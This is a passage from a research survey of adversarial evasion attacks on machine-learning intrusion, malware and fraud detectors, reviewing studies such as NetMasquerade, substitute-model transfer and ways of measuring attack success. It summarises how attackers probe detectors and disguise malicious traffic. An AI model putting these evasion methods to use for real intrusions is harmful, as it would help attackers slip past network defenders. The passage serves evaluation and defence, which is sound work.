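Score-based and decision-based attacks need an answer to every query, but an intrusion detector's alerts go to the defender's security staff, so the attacker sees nothing until someone acts on them. An analyst may take days to review an alert, and may choose to watch the attacker instead of blocking them. If nothing happens after a test flow, the attacker can't tell whether the flow evaded detection or raised an alert that is still waiting for review.

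Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could get feedback. The detector may be linked to a system that automatically blocks what it flags. The attacker may have access to the detector's logs, which is unlikely. Or the target may use a commercial product that the attacker can test privately. Private testing removes the limit on queries, but the attacker must find out which product the target uses, buy it and imitate the target's network and settings.

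elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reached a similar view with an attack tree. This is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into conditions, some of which are alternatives while others must all hold at once. One branch of their tree covers changes to features, and the other covers changes to packets. Attackers can reach packets much more easily than features. But they must then keep the traffic valid and harmful, deal with side-effect features, and still learn enough about the features and the model to know which changes would help.

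The tree leaves three routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider somewhat feasible. An attacker can make blind changes to the traffic, but these may make it easier to detect. The attacker can instead watch for indirect signs of the detector's behaviour, such as response times, but these also vary with network load. The third route is to train a substitute model, which requires data similar to the target's.

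An attacker who can see the classifier's outputs still has to avoid attention while querying it. Each query adds suspicious traffic to the defended network, and Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful attacker to spread queries over days or weeks. The decision-based attacks from image research were not designed for such slow querying. At one query per minute, HopSkipJump's ten-round search of about 2,250 queries would take a day and a half, and its forty-round search of about 17,000 would take 12 days. The 1.2 million calls that the Boundary Attack used on one image would take more than two years.

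Those figures are for a single adversarial example. HopSkipJump tests points on both sides of the decision boundary. If about half of them fall on the malicious side, even the shorter search would set off around a thousand alarms. Apruzzese and colleagues thought a few dozen queries would probably not prompt an investigation.

### An attack that needs only "blocked" or "passed"

The best evidence that limited feedback can be enough is NetMasquerade, an attack described in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The attacker sends test traffic, called probes, and learns only whether the detector blocked each one or let it pass.

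NetMasquerade needs few probes because it first learns what normal traffic looks like. Its transformer, Traffic-BERT, trains on more than a million flows from public recordings by filling in missing packet sizes and gaps between packets. A second program then uses reinforcement learning to choose which gap to change or where to insert an extra packet, and Traffic-BERT supplies the values. The second program's reward rises when more of the flow gets through and falls with each change. It makes at most ten changes per flow and never alters the contents or size of an existing packet.

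NetMasquerade's probes are also more useful than HopSkipJump's queries because they train a policy that can alter later flows without more feedback. Against a detector called NetBeacon, the attack reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. Training usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, though some harder cases may need more.

Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade against six detectors, using twelve kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks. They report a success rate of over 96.65% in 80 scenarios. That figure matches the average over the 72 combinations in their main results table, where individual rates range from 74.75% to 99.99%. The other eight scenarios appear to be tests against BARS, a defence that guarantees that small changes in features won't change the label. NetMasquerade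 still did well against BARS because inserting a few packets can change the features by more than the guarantee covers.

(For one detector, Kitsune, the text gives a success rate of 99.1% and the table gives 91.77%. Only the table's figure fits the overall average.)

Blind changes, made without feedback or a model of normal traffic, succeeded much less often than NetMasquerade, which suggests that both matter a lot. With the same number of changes, random timing alone still had average success rates of 11% to 22%, depending on the detector, and random timing combined with packet injection reached 39% to 53%.

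### Whether the altered attacks still work

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the changes for only two of the twelve kinds of traffic, both floods. They compared the distribution of sending rates before and after the changes, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, and got 0.009 and 0.013. The floods therefore kept almost the same rate. This doesn't show that the floods would still make a victim's service fail, and the inserted packets may add to the rate without adding to the attack.

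For the other ten, the evidence is an argument from how NetMasquerade is built. It leaves the original contents unchanged, so an attack that depends on those contents should still work. This argument is reasonable for a web attack carried in a few packets, but less certain for an attack that depends on timing. Liu and colleagues replayed public recordings against research detectors they had trained themselves, and did not test a deployed product.

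### What NetMasquerade assumes about the defender

NetMasquerade works against a detector that sits in the path of incoming traffic and drops or slows the flows it flags. The detector must also ignore packet contents and let the sender try again. Liu and colleagues argue that such detectors exist, because blocking an address could cut off many legitimate users who share it. They also cite the default settings of open-source in-line detectors.

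The attack loses much of its power if these conditions don't hold:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The detector drops flagged traffic | If it only sends alerts, every probe gets through and the attacker learns nothing |
| It does not block the source | A detected probe can cost the attacker an address, and later probes from there fail whatever they look like |
| Nothing inspects packet contents | Harmless probes may pass a content filter that later stops the real attack |
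| The detector stays the same | The attacker learns to evade a model that the defender has since replaced |

Liu and colleagues tested unreliable feedback. When 5% of the answers were wrong, the success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and at 30% it fell further but did not collapse. The test doesn't show what would happen if the defender blocked source addresses. Once the defender blocks an address, every later probe from it looks like a failure, so the errors are all false failures and accumulate as the attacker continues.

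Apruzzese and colleagues had already named automatic blocking as a possible source of feedback and called such systems common. They thought an attacker would need good intelligence to know that the detector controlled the blocking. NetMasquerade shows that once an attacker has this signal, about a thousand probes can be enough. The two papers also describe different attackers. NetMasquerade's attacker is outside the network and controls a botnet, so losing a few machines matters little. An attacker with only one compromised machine inside the network could lose all access after a single alert.

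### Evading a substitute first

An attacker who sees none of the detector's outputs can still craft adversarial examples against a substitute model. Two studies from 2026 tested how often such examples also evade the real detector.

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors for networks of smart devices. Their method directly changes only a flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. It moves these values towards the average for benign traffic, adjusts the features that depend on them, and stops when the substitute model classifies the flow as benign. At each step it tries every combination of the three features so that it can change as few as possible.

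The original detectors scored above 90% on the usual measures. Against the altered flows, average detection rates fell to 49% for nearest neighbours, 52% for a decision tree, 53% for a Random Forest and 64% for XGBoost. The attacker didn't need to guess the target's algorithm, since a Random Forest substitute gave the lowest detection rate against all four detectors.

However, the experiment favoured the attacker. Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained the defender's models on one half and the attacker's on the other, so both sides learned from the same test network and the same kinds of attack. A real outsider would have to build a similar network and generate traffic on it, as the paper's own scenario describes, and a substitute model trained on that traffic might be much less accurate. elShehaby and Matrawy make the same objection to an earlier attack by Debicha's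 group.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared more attacks and detectors. Alatawi ran eight attacks against one neural network and gave the altered rows to fifteen detectors, including tree ensembles and linear models. The median success rates for PGD, FGSM and DeepFool were between 82% and 88%. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, and JSMA was among the least successful. (The paper gives the average across all attacks as 41% in its abstract and 56% in a later section.)

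When Alatawi combined the most accurate detectors into voting ensembles, PGD examples still succeeded up to 98% of the time. The majority vote can be wrong when most of the detectors make the same mistake.

These high rates are weak evidence about real traffic, and Alatawi describes the experiment as a test of features, not packets. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, but their outputs are also among the most likely to break basic validity rules. Debicha and colleagues found lower rates, but their results are more relevant because their attacker changed three quantities that a sender can at least influence.

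### When the detector changes overnight

Most experiments attack a fixed model, but a defender may retrain a detector regularly to keep up with new traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining alone weakens attacks. They trained three kinds of detector on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset divided by day, and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new records, with no adversarial examples in any of the training data.

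They used the first day's gradients to create FGSM, PGD and BIM examples, then tested them on that day's model and on the next two. The table shows the percentage of malicious rows that each detector caught under PGD:

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
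| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Out-of-date gradients helped the attacker much less. The paper also reports that the convolutional network's overall accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% on the first day. Most of that drop came from false alarms, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered the benign rows as well. A real attacker would have no reason to do that except to flood the defender with alerts.

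The result covers three days, one dataset and attacks on rows. Retraining also restores the support vector machine's scores to their pre-attack values to three decimal places, which is surprising because a linear model retrained on partly the same data would normally keep similar weights.

This experiment is also hard to reconcile with Alatawi's. If a PGD example often fools a different kind of model, it should often still fool the same model after one day's retraining. Larger perturbations usually transfer better, so different perturbation budgets might explain the conflict, but neither paper reports its budget.

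Retraining probably does little against blind changes, as elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge, because those changes don't depend on the model. Its effect on NetMasquerade would depend on how fast the attacker can probe. The stage of NetMasquerade that uses feedback took about an hour on its developers' equipment, so an attacker who could probe at that speed might adapt to each day's model. At one probe per minute, 1,000 to 2,000 probes would take 17 to 33 hours, and a detector that changes daily could change again before the attacker finished adapting. Neither group tested NetMasquerade against a regularly retrained detector.

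### The case for assuming the attacker knows everything

Many researchers would still test a detector against a white-box attacker, because secrecy can fail. A detector may stay in use for years, and in that time an employee could leak the model or an attacker could break into the vendor. A defender who relied on secrecy might not find out that it had failed. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century. Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

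Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the phishing detector that Google built into its Chrome browser. Anyone could test web pages against the detector as often as they liked, and researchers used this access to work out its algorithm, parameters and most important features. They then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A detector on a defender's own server is harder to study, but a commercial product that anyone can buy may be closer to the Chrome case.

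Another advantage of white-box tests is that if a complete search with full knowledge finds no evading flow among all the changes an attacker could make, a less informed attacker won't find one either. But an attacker without the model may be unable to find an evading flow that a white-box attack finds in seconds.

elShehaby and Matrawy used white-box attacks for a related reason. They argued that if simple retraining helps against the most capable attacker, it is likely to help against weaker ones. This reasoning is less secure than it looks, because their attacker had full knowledge only of the first day's model. Examples tuned closely to one model may suffer more from retraining than cruder changes would.

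Both groups also warn that defenders may spend money on unrealistic threats and neglect more likely ones. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an earlier paper in which researchers from industry and universities could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients.

A worst-case test should combine full knowledge of the detector with realistic limits on the traffic, as PANTS does. The test attacker should have the model's weights because those can leak, but shouldn't be free to write any values into the feature row. Even with the weights, a sender can't transmit 10 packets totalling 6,000 bytes with a mean packet size of 550, because the mean would be 600.

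## How to measure attack success

Researchers define both the numerator and the denominator of a success rate differently. Some count any wrong label as a success, while others require a valid row of data, packets that still evade the detector, or an attack that still works. Some divide by the number of inputs they altered, while others count only the inputs the model had labelled correctly before the attack. Depending on these choices, the same experiment can yield a success rate of 80% or 6%.

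### Four common measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of malware detectors, divides the number of samples that evade the detector by the number of malware samples it originally caught. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection on in-vehicle networks, divides by the number of all altered samples, so an input that the model already got wrong can count as a success.

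*Misclassification rate* is the share of altered inputs that get any wrong label. For an intrusion detector, this includes benign traffic that now raises an alarm. The vehicle study reports missed attacks and false alarms separately, because an attacker might want either.

Combining results for malicious and benign traffic can hide how often attacks evade detection. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, wrote flow features out as text and had large language models classify them. On the HIKARI-2021 traffic dataset, an attack changed an average of 30.8% of the labels that had been correct. For malicious flows alone, the figure was 57%, but this may include flows labelled as the wrong type of attack, which would still raise an alarm. Li also counts a reply that matches none of the permitted labels as a misclassification, although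 a real system might treat such a reply as suspicious.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under attack. Anything that makes the attack fail raises this number, including a poor attack algorithm.

*Detection rate under attack* is the share of malicious inputs that the detector still flags. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) uses it as the main measure. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead measures attack success by the false-negative rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector misses. This rate also includes flows that the detector missed before anyone altered them.

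### One attack, several success rates

Take a hypothetical test with 1,000 malicious flows. The detector catches 950 of them before the attack, and the experimenter alters only those 950:

| Stage | Flows remaining | Share of the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector caught the original flow | 950 | 100% |
| The altered row fools the detector | 760 | 80% |
| The row is also valid | 190 | 20% |
| Packets built from the row still fool the detector | 95 | 10% |
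| The altered traffic still does its job | 57 | 6% |

All four success rates are correct, but each measures something different. An experimenter could also divide the 57 working attacks by the 190 valid rows that fooled the detector and report a 30% success rate. That figure measures how often those rows survive the later stages, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance of evading the detector.

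Other measures from the literature give yet more figures for the same test:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, counting every altered row | (50 + 760) / 1,000 | 81% |
| Robust accuracy, counting invalid rows as detected | (950 − 190) / 1,000 | 76% |
| Share of label changes that are valid | 190 / 760 | 25% |
| Share of evading packet sequences that still work | 57 / 95 | 60% |

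If only working attacks count, the false-negative rate is (50 + 57) / 1,000, or 10.7%. Nearly half of that comes from the 50 flows the detector had missed from the start.

Attacks that go through a substitute model add more possible denominators for the success rate. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) reports a separate rate for each step. In one test on video-streaming records, 67.6% of the altered rows fooled the substitute, and 73.7% of those also fooled the target, for an overall success rate of 49.8%. The paper also excludes every row that either model misclassified before it was altered. On a dataset of hospital patients, this removed 31% of the test rows, so the success rate there describes only the remaining 69%.

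The number of valid rows depends on what the experimenter checks. Li reports a constraint violation rate of 0%, but that check only confirms that the attack left certain features unchanged, so packet counts could still be fractional. Li acknowledges that the 0% is a check on the code, not evidence that the traffic is realistic. When Li rounded the whole-number features on NSL-KDD, the success rate fell by 22% to 26% at perturbation budgets of 0.15 and above.

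### Which figure bounds which

Each stage of the hypothetical test only removes flows. The 80% is therefore an upper bound on how many of this attack's outputs could be valid, the 20% on how many valid rows could lead to evading packets, and so on down to the 6%.

The detector's vulnerability, by contrast, is the share of the 950 flows for which an attacker could produce some working version that evades detection. Given the 57 successes, this share is at least 6% if the function test is sound. It could be much higher, because a better attack might find working versions of flows on which this one failed. It could exceed 80%, because the attack may also have missed some rows that fool the detector.

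Reporting the 80% as the detector's vulnerability overstates what the test found, because 570 of the 760 rows are invalid. But the 20% that remain after filtering can understate the vulnerability, because a filter can't find valid rows that the attack missed.

The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that an upper bound on the vulnerability requires a complete search under rules that permit everything the attacker can do. If such a search found adversarial rows for 900 of the 950 flows, the true share of vulnerable flows would lie between 6% and about 95%. A better attack could raise the lower bound but wouldn't change the upper one.

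### Filtering afterwards or enforcing the rules during the attack

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much filtering can understate vulnerability. They tested fraud and credit-risk models on four public datasets, varying how they handled the rules while keeping the data, model and perturbation budget the same.

The main experiment used CAPGD, a gradient attack for tabular data, against a small neural network. One version enforced no rules during the attack and discarded invalid rows afterwards. Another repaired part of each row after every step. On loan data, for example, it recalculated the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A third version also locked the features that an attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records.

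The table shows how many valid rows had a changed label, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Filter afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and locked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering alone would have found almost no valid attacks on the model, even though thousands exist. This is strong evidence that a low count after filtering can depend mostly on the attack algorithm and little on the model.

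Locking features on the loan data increased the number of valid successes, even though it gave the attacker fewer options. Repair alone changed about 2,829 labels, but only 2,071 of those rows (73%) were valid. With features locked as well, the attack changed 2,832 labels, all in valid rows, because locking stopped it from making changes that broke rules the repair step didn't cover. A complete search could never find fewer valid attacks with more features available, so 2,071 underestimates how many were possible with repair alone.

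On the payment data, locking had the opposite effect and removed almost all the successes. The payment model relied largely on features the attacker couldn't change, while the loan model relied on ones the attacker could. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and attacker control need separate measurements.

Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, which could include a legitimate record that the model now flags, so these counts are not evasion rates. If the attack ran on the whole loan test set of about 26,800 records, the 2,832 changed predictions are about 11% of the total, but the paper doesn't show what share of the bad loans evaded detection.

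The tests also never changed a categorical feature such as card type, which is an obvious option for an attacker. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the column for the original category can fall from 1 only to 0.9, and the others can rise only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest value back to 1, so it always restores the original category. A fraudster who could use a different type of card might do better than these results suggest.

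*FraudBench* also shows how filtering can distort a standard performance score. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks fraudulent records above legitimate ones. It is more informative than accuracy when fraud is rare, because a model that approves everything can have very high accuracy. On the payment data, the unconstrained attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075, and filtering brought it back to 0.433.

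According to the paper, filtering removes invalid records before scoring. But no valid altered records were left for this dataset, so there would have been nothing to score. The identical values suggest that the benchmark put the original records back. If so, the filtered score measures the model's performance without an attack.

Filtering also changed which model ranked first under Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes. On the payment data, the neural network had the best PR-AUC before filtering, and XGBoost had the best afterwards. Filtering probably restored most of the original records, so the second ranking may mainly show which model performs better without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced during the search, so neither ranking shows which model would best withstand an attacker who follows the rules.

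### When a failed search looks like robustness

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, covering botnet traffic, phishing addresses, Windows malware, loans and hospital patients. They used CAA, which enforces the rules during the attack, so their results avoid the worst effects of filtering. They attacked only correctly classified rows from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses. As in their earlier tests, they counted invalid rows as correctly classified.

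Accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Five networks with standard training detected between 92.5% and 94.4% of phishing addresses before the attack, but between 8.9% and 58.0% under attack.

Unconstrained attacks were no better as a guide, even for ranking networks with standard training. Among these networks, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between accuracy under unconstrained attacks and accuracy under constrained attacks.

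All five networks kept at least 93% accuracy under attack on the malware data, and the paper describes them as completely robust. It also says this data is hard to attack because it has 24,222 features, most of which appear in every rule. As with the botnet data, the high accuracy may mean that the networks are strong or that CAA rarely found a valid row.

### The strongest attack on each flow

An attacker needs only one working version of a flow, so averaging success rates over several attacks can understate the share of flows that are vulnerable. Suppose two attacks each produce working evasions for 57 of the 950 detected flows, an average success rate of 6%. If both attacks succeed on the same flows, 6% of flows are vulnerable, but if they succeed on different ones, the figure is 12%. Adding a third attack that always fails lowers the average to 4%, although the same flows remain vulnerable.

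Real results show the same problem. Li tested the language model Gemma2-9B with three attacks on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The attacks had success rates of 49.8%, 52.2% and 0.3%. The average is 34.1%, well below what an attacker could achieve with either of the first two. AURORA's standard score has this fault too, since ZOO's zero success rates raise it.

Averaging over target models can also mislead. On HIKARI-2021, Li's gradient-based attack succeeded on 30.8% of flows against the language models, 44.1% against the tree ensemble LightGBM and 3.9% against a small neural network. LightGBM was the most vulnerable, but averaging its figure with the neural network's gives 24%, which makes the language models look more vulnerable than conventional detectors. Li attributes the neural network's low figure to poor transfer from the XGBoost substitute, so it isn't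 good evidence of resistance.

The better summary counts a flow as vulnerable if any of the attacks produces a working version of it that evades the classifier. CAA partly does this, because it runs its slower search on every row where the faster one failed.

This combined figure applies to an attacker who can find out which attack works on which flow, for example by testing them all privately on a copy of the detector. An attacker who gets no feedback has to choose one attack in advance, and a wrong choice may raise an alarm, so the success rate of a single method is more relevant to them.

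### Distance as cost or stealth

In tabular data, the distance between the altered rows and the originals is a weak measure of both the resources an attack requires and how easily a defender could notice it, though many papers report it for these purposes.

The automotive study scales every field from 0 to 1, takes the largest change to any field in each malicious packet, and averages this over all malicious packets. An average of 0.1 could mean that the attack changed a field by a tenth of its range in every packet, or that it changed a field by its full range in one packet out of ten and left the rest unchanged. These attacks might differ greatly in how much effort they take and how easy they are to detect.

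Simonetto and colleagues used L2 distance in *TabularBench* but acknowledge that nobody has compared the competing measures of imperceptibility with one another or with human judgement. Zeng and colleagues suggest that future tests use budgets based on money and the attacker's costs.

Itzhakev and colleagues argue that L2 and L-infinity make sense only when all features are numerical and share a scale. They keep L0 as a rough measure of effort, because it counts how many features the attacker has to change. They propose two other criteria for stealth.

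The first is coherence, which means that an altered row looks normal for the class the model now assigns to it. They train a separate anomaly detector on unaltered rows from each class. If an attack row now gets the label "benign", they compare it only with benign rows, because a slightly altered attack may still look like an ordinary attack but be unusual for benign traffic. The detectors are isolation forests, which flag rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and autoencoders, which flag rows that they can't accurately rebuild from a compressed version.

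The other criterion is consistency in how the model reached its decision, as distinct from arithmetical consistency between features. Itzhakev and colleagues calculate SHAP values for each row and flag the row if any feature's contribution to the output falls outside the range seen in training rows of the assigned class.

One study tested seven attacks against four tree-based models, using data on Twitter users, hospital patients and video streaming. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump queried the target, and the other five used a substitute neural network. On the Twitter data, the two querying attacks succeeded every time. But an isolation forest, which detects anomalies, flagged all of the Boundary Attack's examples, so a 100% success rate is a poor measure of how the attack would do against a defender who also looked for anomalies.

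Distance was also a poor measure of stealth on the Twitter data. HopSkipJump usually moved rows a shorter L2 distance than the substitute-based attacks, but the anomaly detectors flagged about half of its examples against two of the four models. They flagged at most a quarter of the examples from the substitute-based attacks that chose features by importance. The detectors flagged no more than 5% of unaltered rows, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

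The two criteria often gave different results. When the Boundary Attack targeted XGBoost on the Twitter data, the isolation forest flagged nearly every example, while the SHAP test flagged 26.4%. On the video data, the SHAP test flagged 90.3% of the examples from one substitute-based attack, but the anomaly detectors flagged almost none.

Comparing each row with its assigned class instead of all the data usually raised the share of altered rows that the SHAP test flagged. For HopSkipJump against a Random Forest on the video data, the share rose from 0% to 87.6%. However, each class has a narrower range than the full data, so a class-specific test will probably flag more unaltered rows too. It should also never flag fewer altered rows than the general test, but it does in a few of the published results, which the paper doesn't explain.

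Neither criterion tests whether a row is realisable. An anomaly detector might accept the impossible flow with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 550, because each value is ordinary on its own. It might also flag an unusually long connection that any attacker could produce.

The same limit applies to how Itzhakev and colleagues adjust dependent features. They predict each one from the other columns with a regression model, which gives a typical value. That is reasonable for a medical score whose formula is unknown, but a mean packet size has to be exact.

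### Keeping benign traffic in the test

A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate under attack. If the test contains only malicious traffic, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is also perfect, because there is no benign traffic to flag by mistake.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, kept benign traffic in their tests for this reason. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that read each flow as text. They tested both on the network they had trained on, on a different network and under attack.

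XGBoost and RoBERTa, both trained on UNSW-NB15, performed almost equally on the original network. When tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both still caught 87% of attacks, so a test with only malicious traffic would have shown no difference between them. But XGBoost wrongly flagged 27% of benign flows, and RoBERTa flagged 78%.

For the attack, Atif and Ali moved 15,000 malicious flows towards the average benign flow and tested them alongside 15,000 unaltered benign flows. They kept counts whole and non-negative and left categories unchanged, but did not build packets. The table shows the F1 scores:

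| Distance moved towards the average benign flow | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 20% | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 40% | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 50% | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 70% | 0.655 | 0.925 |

The false-positive rates stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's higher scores did not come from flagging everything. But RoBERTa was trained only once, and another run could give different results.

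The automotive study leaves out false positives on the grounds that an attacker doesn't alter benign traffic. This is sound for comparing a fixed detector before and after an attack, because its false-positive rate can't change. But the rate can differ between detectors, or after a detector is retrained or given a new cut-off, so those comparisons need to include it.

Precision is higher here than it would be on a real network because there are equal numbers of malicious and benign flows. At its worst, XGBoost caught 45% of the altered attacks, and 98.8% of its alarms were correct. With one malicious flow for every 100 benign ones, as in Goldschmidt and Chudá's example, its precision would be about 44%.

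The scores do not fall steadily as the attack gets stronger. Atif and Ali highlight the 50% setting, where RoBERTa leads by 17 points. An attacker would choose 20% against XGBoost and 40% against RoBERTa, which gives a gap of 27 points. Choosing the best setting for each flow could lower both scores further.

At the 100% setting, every altered flow becomes the same row. XGBoost misses that row and gets an F1 score of 0, while RoBERTa catches it and gets 0.996. Each model's result depends on a single decision repeated 15,000 times, so Atif and Ali draw no conclusions from these scores. Even at lower settings, the 15,000 attacks contain only about 8,350 distinct rows.

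### Results for each type of attack

An overall success rate can hide a detector's complete failure on one type of attack. Suppose the 950 detected flows in the hypothetical test include 50 password-guessing flows, and all 50 are among the 57 working evasions. The overall success rate is still 6%, but the detector no longer catches any password guessing.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found large differences between types of network attack. They applied FGSM and PGD to traffic from connected devices, which included eleven types of attack and a benign class. F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans for targets, but by only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing.

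This is good evidence for reporting each class separately, but weak evidence that real scans are easier to disguise. The experiment altered rows without enforcing traffic rules, and the inputs included each flow's identifier and timestamp. Raj and colleagues concede that all their FGSM and PGD examples would produce broken packets.

They also support the difference with a robustness score called CLEVER, which they calculate as the average distance between flows of the same class. That calculation doesn't use the detector, so it can't show that different detectors share a weakness.

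The F1 score for a single class can also be misleading. If a detector labels a port scan as another kind of scan, F1 falls even though the detector still raises an alarm. Scores for small classes are especially hard to interpret. The test data contained only one ARP spoofing flow, in which a machine impersonates another on the local network. One neural network had an F1 score of 4.1% for that class before any attack, which is consistent with it catching the single flow and giving the same label to about 47 others. Its detection rate would then be 100%, but one flow is too few to support any conclusion.

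The overall accuracy figures are even more ambiguous. Random Forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under the weakest FGSM attack. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test data, so the forest may have labelled almost everything benign and missed nearly every attack flow, which would also fit the reported F1. But the paper says the forest's classification of benign traffic also failed, which would suggest many false alarms. Separate detection and false-positive rates would show which happened.

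### What to report

A reader can compare results from different studies only if each one reports the following:

- *Denominator.* How many flows the experimenter tried to alter, how many the detector had caught beforehand, and how many distinct rows they contained. Raw counts for each stage let readers calculate whichever rate they need.
- *Constraints.* Which features the attack could change, which rules it had to obey, the perturbation budget and the scaling behind it, and whether the rules applied during the search or afterwards. The unaltered rows should go through the same checks, since a filter such as Grini and colleagues' may reject genuine traffic.
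- *Level of realisation.* Whether the successes are rows, simulated packets, replayed recordings or live traffic.
- *Function test.* What the altered traffic had to achieve, how the experimenter checked it, and how often the original traffic passed the same test.
- *Access.* What the attacker knew about the features, training data and model, and whether the attacker could see scores, labels or only blocked connections.
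- *Queries.* How many each success required, including those spent on failed attempts, and how many would have raised an alarm. *PhantomCall* also measures how many successes an attack produces in a given time.
- *Per-class results.* How many flows of each attack type the detector labelled benign, with the number tested, alongside the false-positive rate on unaltered benign traffic.

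## Whether unrealisable examples are still useful to defenders

Defenders also use adversarial examples as training data. In adversarial training, an attack alters the training rows and the model learns to give the altered rows their original labels. The aim is to find the model parameters θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in S.

Here L is the loss, S is the set of changes the attack may make, and E is the average over the training data. The formula doesn't require x + δ to describe anything real, so training can include impossible rows. An attacker can't use such rows, but training on them might still help a detector resist realisable attacks.

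### The case for cheap examples

Feature-space attacks are fast and work on almost any tabular data. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) timed them against more realistic attacks. On botnet traffic, PGD, a feature-space attack, took an average of 0.12 seconds to alter a row, while FENCE, which keeps linked columns consistent, took 0.95 seconds. The gap was much wider for Windows malware, where PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED, which modifies the program file and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

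Someone also has to build the realistic attack first. Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no generic method for altering real objects across domains, so researchers keep designing separate attacks for PDF files, web pages and programs.

There is also a logical argument for training on impossible rows. Suppose a set S contains every change that a realisable attack could make to a row, along with many that no attack could make. If the model labels the row correctly after every change in S, no realisable attack can evade the model. This argument relies on the theorem that every real attack has a counterpart in feature space.

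This containment argument is valid, but its premises often fail. S may leave out changes that an attacker can make. In the FGSM example, waiting a minute before the last packet raises the flow's scaled duration by 6, 60 times a perturbation budget of 0.1. A detector that resisted every change within that budget could still miss the delayed flow. The attack used in training may also fail to find the most damaging change in S, so an attacker with a better search could still evade the detector.

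Training a model to resist impossible changes can also make it less accurate. Suppose a malicious flow and a benign one differ by 0.15 in every scaled column. The row halfway between them is within 0.1 of both, so training with a budget of 0.1 requires the model to give that row both labels. No model can do this, and the compromise may shift the decision boundary so that the model mislabels real traffic. If the halfway row is impossible, the defender loses that accuracy without gaining any protection.

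### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether cheap examples protect against realistic attacks in three domains. They hardened models by training them on adversarial examples, then attacked them. The table shows the percentage of the realistic attack's examples that each model labelled correctly:

| Data and realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
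|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News articles, TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On text, training on unrealisable examples helped a little. These examples came from DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, and a proofreading program caught 87.4% of them. The program caught only 7.31% of the examples from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Training on the misspellings gave 12% to 31% as much improvement as training on TextFooler examples. Against PWWS, another synonym attack that neither model had trained on, it gave 36% to 56% as much. Extending the training from 5 rounds to 20 did not eliminate the difference.

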